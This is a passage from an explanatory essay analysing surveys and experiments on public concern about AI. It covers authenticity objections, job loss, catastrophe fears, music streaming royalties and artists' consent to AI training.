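| Accuracy | AI-written books accused | Human-written books accused | Share of accusations that are wrong |
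|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 5.0 | 45.0 | 90% |
| 58% | 5.8 | 37.8 | 87% |
| 75% | 7.5 | 22.5 | 75% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 9.0 | 50% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.9 | 8% |

When human-written texts outnumber AI-generated ones nine to one, even a reader who judges 90% of each kind correctly makes as many false accusations as correct ones. In one study in Ramos's review, 63 university lecturers recognized 57% of AI-generated texts and 64% of human ones. At those rates, and with the same nine-to-one ratio, 85% of the accusations would be wrong.

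The assumption that AI wrote only 10 of the books matters much more. If it wrote 50, a reader with 58% accuracy would make 29 correct accusations and 21 false ones, so 42% of the accusations would be wrong. As AI-written books become more common, an accusation is more likely to be right, even if readers get no better at judging.

A second opinion helps less than one might expect. If two readers with 58% accuracy judge the original 100 books independently, about 83% of the accusations they agree on are still wrong. Real readers would probably do worse, because they rely on the same misleading clues and so tend to make the same mistakes.

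Accusing only on solid evidence helps more. Suppose a careful reader looks for untraceable authors and chatbot replies left in the text, and accuses three of the 10 AI-written books and one of the 90 human ones. Only a quarter of those accusations are wrong, though seven AI-written books go unnoticed. Few Amazon reviewers mention AI at all, so most are also more restrained than the reader in the example. The 87% therefore illustrates the risk of judging books by their style and is not an estimate of how many accusations on Amazon are false.

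### Showing how the work was made

An accused author can't prove innocence with the finished text, but can show how it was written. The teenager with the em dash might show the teacher earlier drafts, or the editing history that many word processors keep. Such records are good evidence of human work but not proof, because a determined cheat could slowly type out a chatbot's essay and add a few corrections.

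LeeYouk built a trial social media feed based on a similar idea. It replaced the plain "AI" label with a record where creators could list the tools they had used, explain why, attach the original picture and mark the parts that AI had changed. In an early interview, one creator said they had not disclosed using AI to fit pictures to a page layout because they feared viewers would assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. The more detailed record lets such a creator disclose the small change without implying that AI made the rest of the post.

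Fifteen creators and 15 viewers then tried the system with pictures related to the conflict between the United States and Iran. Creators said it helped them explain their decisions, and viewers used the records when judging whom to trust. But viewers who approved of a disclosure did not always trust what the picture showed. A full history can also reveal more than a creator wants to share, and one artist regarded prompts as private creative work.

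Records like these are most useful to people who expect to be challenged. A novelist who writes longhand and throws away each draft has done nothing wrong but would have little to show an accuser.

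## How authenticity, jobs and catastrophe rank in surveys

Readers who accuse a novelist of using AI care who wrote the book, but they may care far more about losing their own jobs to AI. Since 2025, several pollsters have compared worries about authenticity, jobs and catastrophe by asking the same people about all three. Their rankings disagree, with job loss first in one survey and joint fifth in another. The share of Americans who express a fear of AI taking over or ending humanity ranges from about 5% to 73%. Opinion has shifted somewhat since then, but differences in the questions probably explain most of the disagreement.

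### Choosing from a list

Anthropic, which sells the chatbot Claude, ran the largest of these surveys (Anthropic, 2026). In November and December 2025, YouGov asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over which of 20 possible harms from AI concerned them personally. Respondents also rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Job loss came first at 64%, followed by cognitive dependency (relying on AI so much that people can't think for themselves) at 56% and misinformation at 52%. No other harm worried a majority.

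AI "going rogue" ranked last, at 27%, among the worries charted in The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*. More people worried about criminals, governments or terrorists using AI than about AI acting on its own.

The ranking shows how many people have each worry, but not how strongly they feel it. Anthropic counted everyone who chose "somewhat worried", the second of five points, or higher. The order would be the same even if all 27% who worried about rogue AI were terrified and most of the 64% who worried about jobs were only somewhat worried.

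Job loss was the top fear among Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%) and in every state, from 57% in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who never used AI. The large sample keeps the national margin of error to 0.6 points, but respondents came from an opt-in panel, and sample size doesn't correct for who chooses to join one. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in what people think of AI, though finding that job loss is the top fear doesn't make its products look good.

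Misinformation ranks first in *What worries people about AI* (2026), a survey of 1,519 US adults that the polling company Verasight conducted in September 2025. Of those surveyed, 86% were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation in AI output, 82% about AI taking jobs, 81% about bias and 67% about people forming relationships with AI.

These figures are much higher than Anthropic's, partly because of the answer options. Verasight's were extremely, very, somewhat and not at all concerned, and the first three all count as concern. If we count only "extremely" and "very", the figure for misinformation drops from 86% to 58%. Anthropic's respondents also had to flag a harm before rating it, so they could easily skip any that didn't trouble them.

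A third list comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked probability samples of about 1,300 US adults whether AI would have a positive or negative impact on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. The table gives percentages for five of these areas.

| Area | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 69 | 6 |
| Children's safety online | 61 | 11 |
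| Employment and jobs | 58 | 12 |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 51 | 12 |
| The creative arts | 43 | 22 |

Jobs come third here because the list includes privacy and children's safety, so a worry's rank depends on what else the pollster asks about. The center asked about the arts in February and March and about the other four areas in June and July, so small differences between the arts and the rest mean little. The 15-point gap between jobs and the arts is probably too big for timing alone to explain. Adults under 30 were more pessimistic about both, with 69% expecting harm to jobs and 53% to the arts.

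### Answering in one's own words

Far fewer people mention job loss when they have to think of the worry themselves. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 57% of US adults rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. In half the sample, Pew asked people who gave a high rating for their main reason, and 1,515 people qualified for the question. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* describes the most common answers, and Pew's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) gives the full count, which shows that 9% mentioned job loss.

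The last column below shows each figure as a share of all adults. For example, 27% of 57% is about 15%.

| Reason for rating the risks high | % of those who rated them high | % of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI erodes human abilities and connections | 27 | 15 |
| It makes information less accurate | 18 | 10 |
| People may not be able to control it | 17 | 10 |
| People will use it for crime and other bad purposes | 11 | 6 |
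| Job loss | 9 | 5 |
| Distrust of AI or technology companies | 9 | 5 |
| Safety, privacy or cybersecurity | 5 | 3 |
| No answer | 16 | 9 |

The percentages add to more than 100 because an answer could go into several categories. The last column leaves out anyone who rated the risks as medium or low, since Pew didn't ask them this question. Some of them surely worry about jobs, so the 5% is the share who volunteered job loss as a reason for seeing high risks, not the share who worry about it.

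Even so, the gap between 64% on Anthropic's list and 5% in Pew's text box is large. A bus driver might readily agree that AI threatens jobs when a list mentions it but write about her son's homework when nobody suggests a topic, and be honest both times.

A comparison within Pew's survey gives a better idea of how much the question format matters, because the answers come from the same sample in the same week. Kennedy and colleagues report that when Pew asked directly, 51% were extremely or very concerned that AI would worsen people's ability to do things on their own. Only about 15% of adults wrote about eroded abilities or connections as a reason for seeing high risks.

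Pew's earlier questions may also have prompted some of the answers. According to the published list of questions, respondents had already said how much control they had over AI in their lives, how important it was to be able to tell AI-made pictures, video and text from human work, and how concerned they were about people losing abilities. These subjects closely match the three most common reasons. None of the published questions before the open-ended one mentioned job loss. Pew did not test whether the order mattered, and these reasons might have been the most common anyway, but the answers were less spontaneous than "in their own words" implies.

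People also give different answers when asked about benefits instead of risks. Pew asked 421 people who rated AI's benefits as low to explain why. Eroded abilities and connections again came first, at 32%, but only 8% mentioned inaccurate information and 7% control, less than half the shares among people explaining high risks. Another 7% mentioned job loss. The two groups were partly different kinds of people, but the change makes sense, because someone who fears that AI will escape control can call it risky and still expect it to cure diseases.

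In longer conversations, people bring up things they might not put in a text box. YouGov had an AI interviewer talk to Americans about AI, and 32% discussed whether AI companies and their leaders behave responsibly. In Pew's survey, only 2% of those who saw high risks wrote that they distrusted technology companies in general. An interviewer can draw out further thoughts with follow-up questions, but it may also steer people toward a topic.

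### Sixteen concerns compared

The study that comes closest to comparing all three worries is much smaller. Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?* reports on 403 Americans recruited online in October 2025 by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making. The researchers searched the internet for complaints about AI and reduced them to 16 concerns. Participants saw the concerns one at a time, in random order, and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned").

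The table ranks the concerns by average rating. Its last column shows which of the three worries each one resembles, if any.

| Rank | Concern | Closest worry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes | Partly authenticity |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation | Partly authenticity |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | None |
| 4 | Elimination of jobs | Jobs |
| 5 | Concentration of power | Partly jobs |
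| 6 | Autonomous weapons | Catastrophe |
| 7 | Giving up more and more control to AI | Catastrophe |
| 8 | Ideological bias | None |
| 9 | Plagiarism of human work | Partly authenticity, partly jobs |
| 10 | Bias and discrimination | None |
| 11 | Inequality | Jobs |
| 12 | People using AI secretly | Authenticity |
| 13 | Superintelligence | Catastrophe |
| 14 | Low-quality AI content | Slop |
| 15 | Relationships with AI | Partly authenticity |
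| 16 | AI systems suffering | None |

The place of each of the three worries in the ranking depends on how it is defined. Catastrophe, for example, is sixth if it means armed drones that choose their own targets, and 13th if it means an AI far more intelligent than people.

Misinformation and scams rank near the top of people's worries and secret AI use ranks near the bottom, though all three involve pretending that a person made or said something. The definition of misinformation included swarms of bots pretending to be human, and the definition of scams included a text message from a machine posing as a person. Secret AI use meant passing off AI-generated writing or art as one's own, as when a student hands in a chatbot's essay. People seem to worry more when the pretense could cost them their savings or distort an election than when it wins someone an undeserved grade.

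Travis M. warns against giving much weight to small differences in rank, because the 95% confidence intervals of many neighboring concerns overlap. The top three concerns are clearly ahead of everything from fifth place down, and AI suffering is clearly last. Secret AI use and superintelligence rank next to each other, and another sample of 403 people might well reverse their order.

Still, the order may be firmer than the overlaps suggest, because the same people rated every concern. Suppose that ratings of each concern have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Each average then has a margin of error of 1.96 × 1.2/√403, or about 0.12, and two intervals stop overlapping only when the averages are 0.24 apart. But a participant who gives one concern a high rating tends to give the others high ratings too, and this tendency largely cancels out when we subtract one rating from another. At the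 study's average correlation between concerns, 0.48, the margin of error for the difference between two averages is:

1.96 × 1.2 × √(2 × (1 − 0.48)) / √403 ≈ 0.12

In this example, a gap of about 0.12 would be enough to separate two concerns, half what the overlap test requires.

All 16 concerns were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48, and one common factor explained about half of the variance in people's answers. So a participant who was very worried about secret AI use was probably also more worried than most about jobs and superintelligence.

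The common factor might be a general unease about AI. It might also partly reflect some people's habit of choosing high numbers for everything. The factor leaves half of the variance unexplained. With a correlation of 0.48, a person's rating of one concern accounts for only about 23% (0.48²) of the variation in their rating of another, so plenty of people worry about jobs but not about superintelligence.

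Participants worried more about society than about themselves. Before they saw the list, 55% expressed high concern about AI's effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. Only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves than for society.

The researchers also tested whether frightening details raise concern. Half the participants read a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the other half also read a longer description with examples. The longer text raised average concern by 0.14 points on the 0–4 scale, a difference that could be due to chance. Mentioning a worry may therefore raise concern much more than describing it vividly does.

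The list reflects what people were complaining about online, and it leaves out data centers, the environment and children's access to inappropriate content. The participants were also paid volunteers, so the ranking is only a rough guide to national opinion.

### Expecting job losses

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 71% of Americans said AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more. The share expecting fewer rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%.

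Other pollsters get almost the same result. In March 2026, 70% of respondents told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would probably reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. In June, 72% agreed with a similar statement in Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026). Polls on AI rarely get such similar results from three differently worded questions.

However, these questions measure what people expect to happen, which may not worry them. A retired teacher, for example, may expect fewer jobs in 2046 without being concerned about it. In a Quinnipiac University Poll, only 30% of employed people were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete, though this was up from 21% a year before.

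The wording matters here too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people how worried they were that AI could cost them their job or reduce their hours. Of all adults, 29% were worried, but 30% weren't working. Among those who were working, the share was 29/70, or about 41%. More workers may worry about this than about becoming obsolete because losing a few shifts is less serious and more likely.

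Worries about jobs and catastrophe can also move in opposite directions. YouGov found that between March 2025 and later that year, the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race rose, while the share expecting AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell.

### Polls on extinction and loss of control

In September 2026, after public warnings about rogue AI agents, several pollsters asked Americans about catastrophe. Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, while Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives a somewhat lower figure. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published the same day and probably about the same poll, reports that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worry that AI models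 will act on their own to harm people.

Other questions produce much smaller numbers. In early 2026, 41% told YouGov they were concerned about a technology ending the human race, while 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation. The question didn't specify AI, so some people may have been thinking of nuclear weapons. Jain, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a May and June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

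| Pollster or report | What people said | % |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73 |
| Common Dreams, September 2026 | Fear that AI could end humanity | 63 |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 38 |
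| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | Worried about rogue AI, on a list of 20 harms | 27 |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Think extinction because of AI is likely | 27 |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Name AI as one of their top two issues | 6 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | Rate AI's risks high and write about AI taking over | 5 |

Some of this range reflects real change, because the highest figures are also the most recent. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this. By September 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. A year earlier, the Clearer Thinking study had found no clear link between politics and concern about superintelligence.

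But the questions also measure different things. A commenter in the forum discussion *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* points out that "how concerned are you" about extinction is ambiguous. One person might answer according to how likely they think extinction is, and another according to how terrible it would be. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably say they are very concerned, because everyone they love would die. They would count toward the 73% who are concerned but not the 27% who think extinction is likely.

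Thinking that extinction is likely also doesn't seem to make AI a political priority. According to Jain, 25% of voters thought it likely but did not list AI among their top two issues. Since 27% thought it likely overall, only roughly 7% of that group listed AI, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who did. The title's "don't care" goes too far, though, because a voter who can list only two issues may well pick the cost of living and health care and still be frightened of AI.

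Comparisons within one survey are safer because everyone answers in the same format. Job loss was 37 points ahead of rogue AI on Anthropic's list and ranked nine places above superintelligence in the Clearer Thinking study. Both surveys are from late 2025, before the warnings of September 2026, so these gaps may be smaller now.

The research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the United States. GZERO Media (2026) reports that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Job losses, loss of control over advanced AI and misuse were among the most common fears, and many people described AI "taking control". By comparison, only 6% of American voters put AI in their top two issues, though Americans were among the most pessimistic people in the Public First survey. People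 are more likely to name something that is still coming when asked about the next five years than when asked about today's most important issues, where prices and wages are more likely answers.

People in rich countries were generally more pessimistic about AI's effect on society, especially in the United States and Canada. Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found growing concern in September 2026, after a week of public warnings about AI.

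### What the categories hide

Survey respondents can mean different things by "misinformation". A woman who fears that a chatbot will tell her the wrong dose of a medicine and a man who fears a fabricated video of his mayor would both select it. Verasight's item, "misinformation in AI output", fits her worry better, while Clearer Thinking's definition, which includes deepfakes and bots, fits his. She objects to false content and might not mind a machine telling her the right dose. His worry is also about fakery, which makes it much closer to an authenticity objection.

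Pew's detailed results break down the "inaccurate information" category. Of the people who saw high risks from AI, 11% wrote that it is hard to tell what is real and what is the result of AI, 6% that AI promotes misinformation and 3% that it makes mistakes. Concern about fakery therefore accounts for more than half of the category. But some concerns about fakery fall outside it. For example, Pew quotes a man who wrote that criminals could use AI to fake people's likeness and voice as an example of worry about crime.

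The "control" category also mixes different concerns. Of the people who saw high risks, 9% wrote about AI taking over and 8% about a lack of control over it. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that a notable share of the answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, two films in which machines turn on people. But she also read out an answer from a man who thought society would regulate AI too slowly. He may have been worried about weak laws rather than a machine uprising.

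These narrower categories change the ranking. In Pew's results, the closest matches to the authenticity, catastrophe and job worries are difficulty telling what is real (11%), AI taking over (9%) and job loss (9%). They are almost tied, and each figure has a margin of error of at least 1.5 points, so the order could be due to chance. Job loss led rogue AI by 37 points on Anthropic's list, but it has no lead in Pew's results, where people wrote down what bothers them.

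The most common answer, given by 27%, was that AI erodes people's abilities and connections. This includes the 22% who wrote that AI makes people dependent, lazy or less thoughtful. These answers concern harm to the person using AI rather than the content itself, while an authenticity objection usually comes from the person reading, watching or listening. A student who has a chatbot write all his essays gets no practice at writing, even if he labels every one and nobody else reads them. Only 1% wrote that AI hurts creativity, and 4% mentioned its effects on education, art or artists.

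The "cognitive dependency" item on Anthropic's list means the same thing, and it too seems to be mostly a worry about the future or about other people. Only about a fifth of those who worried about it said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry.

### The missing question

None of these surveys reports both how many people object to AI-generated content simply because a machine made it and how many worry about jobs or catastrophe. Clearer Thinking's item on secret AI use comes closest, but it covers deception, which an honest label would remove. Its definition also mentions breaking academic rules, so participants might have been thinking about cheating.

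The other survey questions measure objections to inauthentic content less directly. The 43% who told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they expect AI to harm the creative arts could be thinking of illustrators' pay. Verasight found that 72% agreed that AI threatens "human connection and authentic relationships", the same share who expected fewer job opportunities, but that question is about friendships and marriages, not songs or reviews. Pew's question isolates origin well by asking how people's opinion of a painting would change if they learned that AI had made it. Although 49% would like the painting less, the question doesn't show whether they would think about its origin at all if they were also worried about their jobs.

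A better survey could ask how concerned people are that more of the songs, pictures and messages they come across will be made by AI, "even if they are good, clearly labeled and put nobody out of work". A second item could describe AI-generated messages passed off as a person's, and others could cover job loss and AI escaping human control. The items would need identical answer options and a random order. Since people readily agree with worries that a pollster suggests, the survey should also make them choose the one that bothers them most. Before showing any items, it should ask people to write what, if anything, bothers them about AI.

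## How the three worries differ and where they overlap

Someone can dislike an AI-generated song even if it is good, clearly labeled and takes no work away from musicians. That objection isn't about jobs, and proof that AI will never escape human control wouldn't change their mind. The table compares the three worries on five points.

| | Authenticity objection | Job worry | Catastrophe worry |
|---|---|---|---|
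| What people object to | Who or what made the content, or a false impression it gives | Lost work, lower pay or concentrated wealth | AI escaping human control or causing disaster on a very large scale |
| Who is wronged | Usually the audience, sometimes a person whose face or voice appears | Workers, including those who never see the content | Potentially everyone, including people who never use AI |
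| Present or predicted | Mostly present | Both | Mostly predicted |
| What evidence would settle it | For deception, records of who made the content and what they wanted people to believe | Changes in work and pay, compared with similar jobs that AI can't do | Tests of what AI systems do and whether people can stop them |
| What would answer it | Honest labels, a human author or a way to avoid the content | Work, pay, bargaining power or a share of the profits | Safer systems or limits on building them |

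It is hard to say who is wronged when a person dislikes machine-made songs. Someone who writes a fake review misleads its readers, but a listener who sees an "AI" label and skips the song has lost very little. The listener's objection is more a view about what music should be than a grievance against anyone. Evidence can't settle that view, because the listener isn't mistaken about any fact.

Evidence can settle more of the argument about jobs, though gathering it takes time. Commissions for book covers might fall because of AI or because publishers had a bad year, so researchers need a comparison with similar work that AI can't do. Nobody wants to wait for the outcome to settle the argument about catastrophe, and ten years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence about a far more capable system released afterward.

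### Removing one worry at a time

Suppose a company pays every musician whose recordings it used as much as they would have earned without AI, then generates a ballad about divorce. The payments don't help a listener who wanted to hear from someone who had been through a divorce, so the authenticity objection remains. Some of the job worry may remain too, because people want more than money from work. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that focus group participants often talked about respect and about being replaceable. A session guitarist who received full pay but was no longer asked to play might well have the same concerns.

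Suppose every AI-generated item is accurately labeled. The illustrator's old client prints "AI-generated cover" on each book, so nobody is fooled, but she is still out of work. The label might win her a few commissions from publishers whose readers prefer human covers. For this reason, some creative workers want labels to protect their income as well as inform the audience. Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues interviewed 20 artists, designers, writers and programmers for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025). Some interviewees saw the lack of any distinction between human and AI work as a threat to their own work.

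If researchers proved that AI could never escape human control or cause a disaster, the manager's unread condolence note would be just as insincere. The job worry might grow, since companies would trust AI with more tasks. Likewise, perfect labels on AI content and full employment would not stop a dangerous system from escaping.

Finally, suppose a town hall replaces the clerk who renews parking permits with a chatbot that says it is a chatbot. It deceives nobody, and few people expect warmth when they renew a permit. Only the worry about jobs applies, and many Americans seem willing to accept the change. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey by Simon Friis and James Riley, who asked 2,357 US adults about samples of jobs from a list of 940. The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with AI as it was in 2025,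 and 58% if AI did the job better and more cheaply. People thought it morally permissible to replace clerks, among other workers.

Friis and Riley found that people objected to AI replacing clergy, childcare workers and therapists, however good the AI was. If a chatbot openly replaced a hospital chaplain who was about to retire anyway, nobody would be deceived or lose a job, but many people would still object to hearing a prayer from something that believes nothing. That objection looks like the complaint about sincerity. But the study measured whether people found the use of AI inherently wrong, not why, so they might have had other reasons, such as doubts about leaving a child with a machine.

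These cases show that each worry can exist without the others. Real disputes often involve more than one, as musicians' campaigns do.

### Diluted royalties

Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay royalties pro rata, as Michigan Public explains, so an artist with 1% of all streams receives 1% of the royalty money. In February 2026, musicians' groups published an open letter against Suno, a company whose AI generates songs on request. In the letter, The Trichordist's *Say No to Suno*, they complain that AI music "dilutes the royalty pools of legitimate artists".

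The loss depends on how often people, or bots, play the AI tracks. If AI tracks get a fraction *f* of all paid streams, a singer who would have earned $10,000 without them earns 10,000 × (1 − *f*) dollars. In spring 2026, Deezer reported that AI tracks made up about 44% of daily uploads but less than 3% of streams. At 3%, the singer would lose $300.

Most of those streams came from bots, which fraudsters use to collect royalties. In January, Deezer had put the fraudulent share at up to 85%. If a service detected all of these fake streams and refused to pay for them, AI tracks would account for less than 0.5% of the paid streams, and the singer would lose about $46. So most of the damage in this example comes from fraud, and fraudsters could also use bots to stream songs that people recorded.

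The loss may also fall unevenly on musicians. According to Complete Music Update's *Suno is a feral pig rampaging through a well tended garden*, the major record labels can negotiate terms that protect their own royalties, which would leave independent artists with more of the loss.

Dilution in itself is a worry about pay, because a thousand hobbyists with guitars would take the same amount from the singer if they attracted as many streams. But deception can increase the loss. Some listeners say they would skip fully AI-generated songs, so some of an invented band's plays would presumably go to human musicians if listeners knew the songs were AI-generated.

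In October 2026, United Musicians and Allied Workers, which campaigns for better pay from streaming, published *UMAW's Statement on Gen AI Music and Streaming Platforms*. The group wants the whole industry to label AI-generated music, streaming platforms to reject it, and Congress to require direct payments to human recording artists only. Labels address deception, payments address income, and a ban would help with both while also pleasing people who just don't want machine-made music. However, the statement defines AI-generated music as the product of systems trained without consent, so it is unclear whether the group would accept songs from a model trained only on music by artists who had agreed.

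The American Federation of Musicians, a union with 70,000 members in the United States and Canada, says it is not fighting technology. In its *Human Made Human Paid* campaign, it demands consent, credit and compensation when companies use musicians' work for AI. It is suing Universal Music Group, Warner Records and Atlantic Records, which it accuses of licensing recordings to Suno and a rival, Udio, without paying the musicians who played on them. If the labels paid those musicians and asked permission in future, the union would have most of what it wants. Judging by its statement, United Musicians and Allied Workers would even then want the AI-generated songs removed from Spotify.

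### Training on work without consent

Everyone Kyi and colleagues interviewed wanted to be paid if AI companies trained models on their work, and almost everyone wanted to be asked first. But their reasons for caring about consent differed. One product designer didn't mind a model learning from designs he had made for his employer, but said he would be "mad" if it learned from his personal projects. A software engineer was fairly comfortable for now, but said he would be more reluctant if the tools could learn enough from his code to threaten his job prospects. The engineer sees consent as a way to protect his income, while the designer wants to protect work he made for himself, and payment might not make up for its use without his permission.

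Many artists don't ask for money. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) reports survey answers from about 250 artists, 61% of whom saw AI models as a threat to art workers. Asked what compensation would be fair, 52% chose an answer that involved no payment to them, including 22% who wanted no payment as long as nobody used their work for profit. AIhub's *Understanding artists' perspectives on generative AI art and transparency, ownership and fairness* (2025), apparently about the same survey, adds that respondents strongly opposed for-profit companies benefiting from their art. This is an economic grievance, but higher fees wouldn't resolve it, because these artists object to others profiting from their work.

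Licensing deals don't necessarily mean that artists have consented either. The Line of Best Fit's *Global coalition demands consent in music industry AI agreements* (2026) reports a complaint by 29 organizations that artists and songwriters were receiving letters saying AI deals already included their work. A record company may have the legal right to license a recording it owns without the consent of the drummer who played on it. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026) argues that the union's dispute with the labels is mainly about who has the authority to make that decision.

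Training AI on human art also complicates the complaint that no human made the result. In *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024), members of the public gave the most credit for AI-generated pictures to the people who prompted them and to the artists whose work was in the training data. The researchers had told them that the models learn from human-created content, which may have made them think of the artists. Still, someone who sees thousands of painters behind an AI-generated picture won't make that complaint, though they may object that the picture hides the people who made it.

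The singer SZA, quoted by Michigan Public, combined several of these objections when she talked about AI covers of songs by the singer Olivia Dean. "She can't even collect the streams," SZA said, which is an objection about money. She also called the Black music that AI produces "weird, stereotypical struggle music", an objection that paying royalties wouldn't resolve.

### Fabricated media and democratic control

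Worries about authenticity and catastrophe overlap where fabricated media could stop a society from governing itself. For example, a fabricated video of a politician taking a bribe could lead a parliament to vote down the law she sponsored, which would have required safety tests for powerful AI systems. Or an AI company could persuade the public that a real video of its staff ignoring a dangerous failure is fake. In both cases, people would lose a chance to control AI because they couldn't agree on what happened.

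Some experts take this possibility about as seriously as dangerous AI capabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 international experts which three of 24 areas of AI risk most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, at 26.8%. Disinformation and influence got 22.1%, and loss of consensus reality, meaning a shared picture of the facts, got 21.6%, the same as dangerous capabilities.

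The two worries overlap in their concern with deception and falsity. The complaint about machine origin plays no part in this overlap. A fake video made with actors and a good makeup artist would do the same harm to the safety law, and a labeled AI-generated song would not threaten parliament. AI matters here because it makes convincing fakes cheap to produce.

### Is "inauthentic" sometimes about money?

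A person who calls an AI-generated picture inauthentic might really be angry about what AI is doing to artists' incomes. This can't explain every authenticity objection. The employee who received the manager's condolence note isn't upset about writers losing work, since the manager would never have hired a writer for it. The economic explanation is more plausible for art and music.

An experiment could test it by changing what people believe about payment. Researchers would show everyone the same picture but tell one group that a person painted it, a second that AI made it and the artists in its training data got nothing, and a third that AI made it and those artists received a fair royalty. If the average ratings were 5.0, 4.4 and 4.8, payment would account for 0.4 of the 0.6-point gap between the first two groups. The remaining 0.2 would have to come from something else, such as a dislike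 of machine-made pictures or worry about artists' future work.

*Generative AI and Artists* (Wang, Bell and colleagues, 2023) tested part of this by asking 168 people to choose between AI-generated wall prints that differed in price, material and how the artist was paid. People would pay more for a print if the artist whose style it used earned a royalty, while a flat fee made no clear difference. They also valued prints that used no named artist's style. So buyers do care how makers of AI art treat artists. But because every print was AI-generated, the study can't show whether royalties would remove the preference for human work.

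In Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*, the researcher Ionela Bara describes another experiment, in which participants saw AI-generated pictures in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half the participants first read that the model had learned from a large set of art images and descriptions, including artists' names. This group judged the pictures less morally acceptable than the other half did, especially when somebody stood to gain money or acclaim from them.

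Participants might have objected to the imitation itself, although the role of money makes their objection look economic. The explanation didn't mention consent or payment, and Sorolla died in 1923. Bara's article says that reading the explanation didn't make the pictures less attractive, but the abstract of the research, *AI Contextual Information Shapes Moral and Aesthetic Judgements of AI-Generated Visual Art*, says that aesthetic appeal fell too. If appeal did fall, some of the disclosure penalty in label experiments may come from people's moral views about how AI companies work.

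People may also do the opposite and cite practical harms when their objection is moral. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that opposition among Americans ranged from 6% to 44% across several uses of AI. Most opponents indicated they would object whatever the consequences, yet those with moral objections typically gave practical reasons. Their convictions also seemed to affect their behavior. When the researchers invited participants back, in some cases 573 days later, those who had expressed stronger moral opposition were less willing to use AI in a task where it would have helped them.

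Someone who says that AI art "takes artists' jobs" might still object if every artist kept their job. Asking them directly about that case would help show whether they would, though people are not always good at predicting their own reactions. For now, concern about money probably explains part of the objection to AI art and very little of the objection to AI-written personal messages.

### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

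Critics often argue that warnings about human extinction distract people from harm that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

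The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, which made it more likely that they would get a striking result by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, people who had read those headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could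 easily have been due to chance. No outside team appears to have repeated the experiments.

This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't immediately make people care less about bias, misinformation or job losses, but the experiments didn't ask about insincere messages or machine-made songs. Participants can also give every risk a ten, whereas a parliamentary committee has limited time and a foundation has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the findings count against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, regulation and institutions' agendas.

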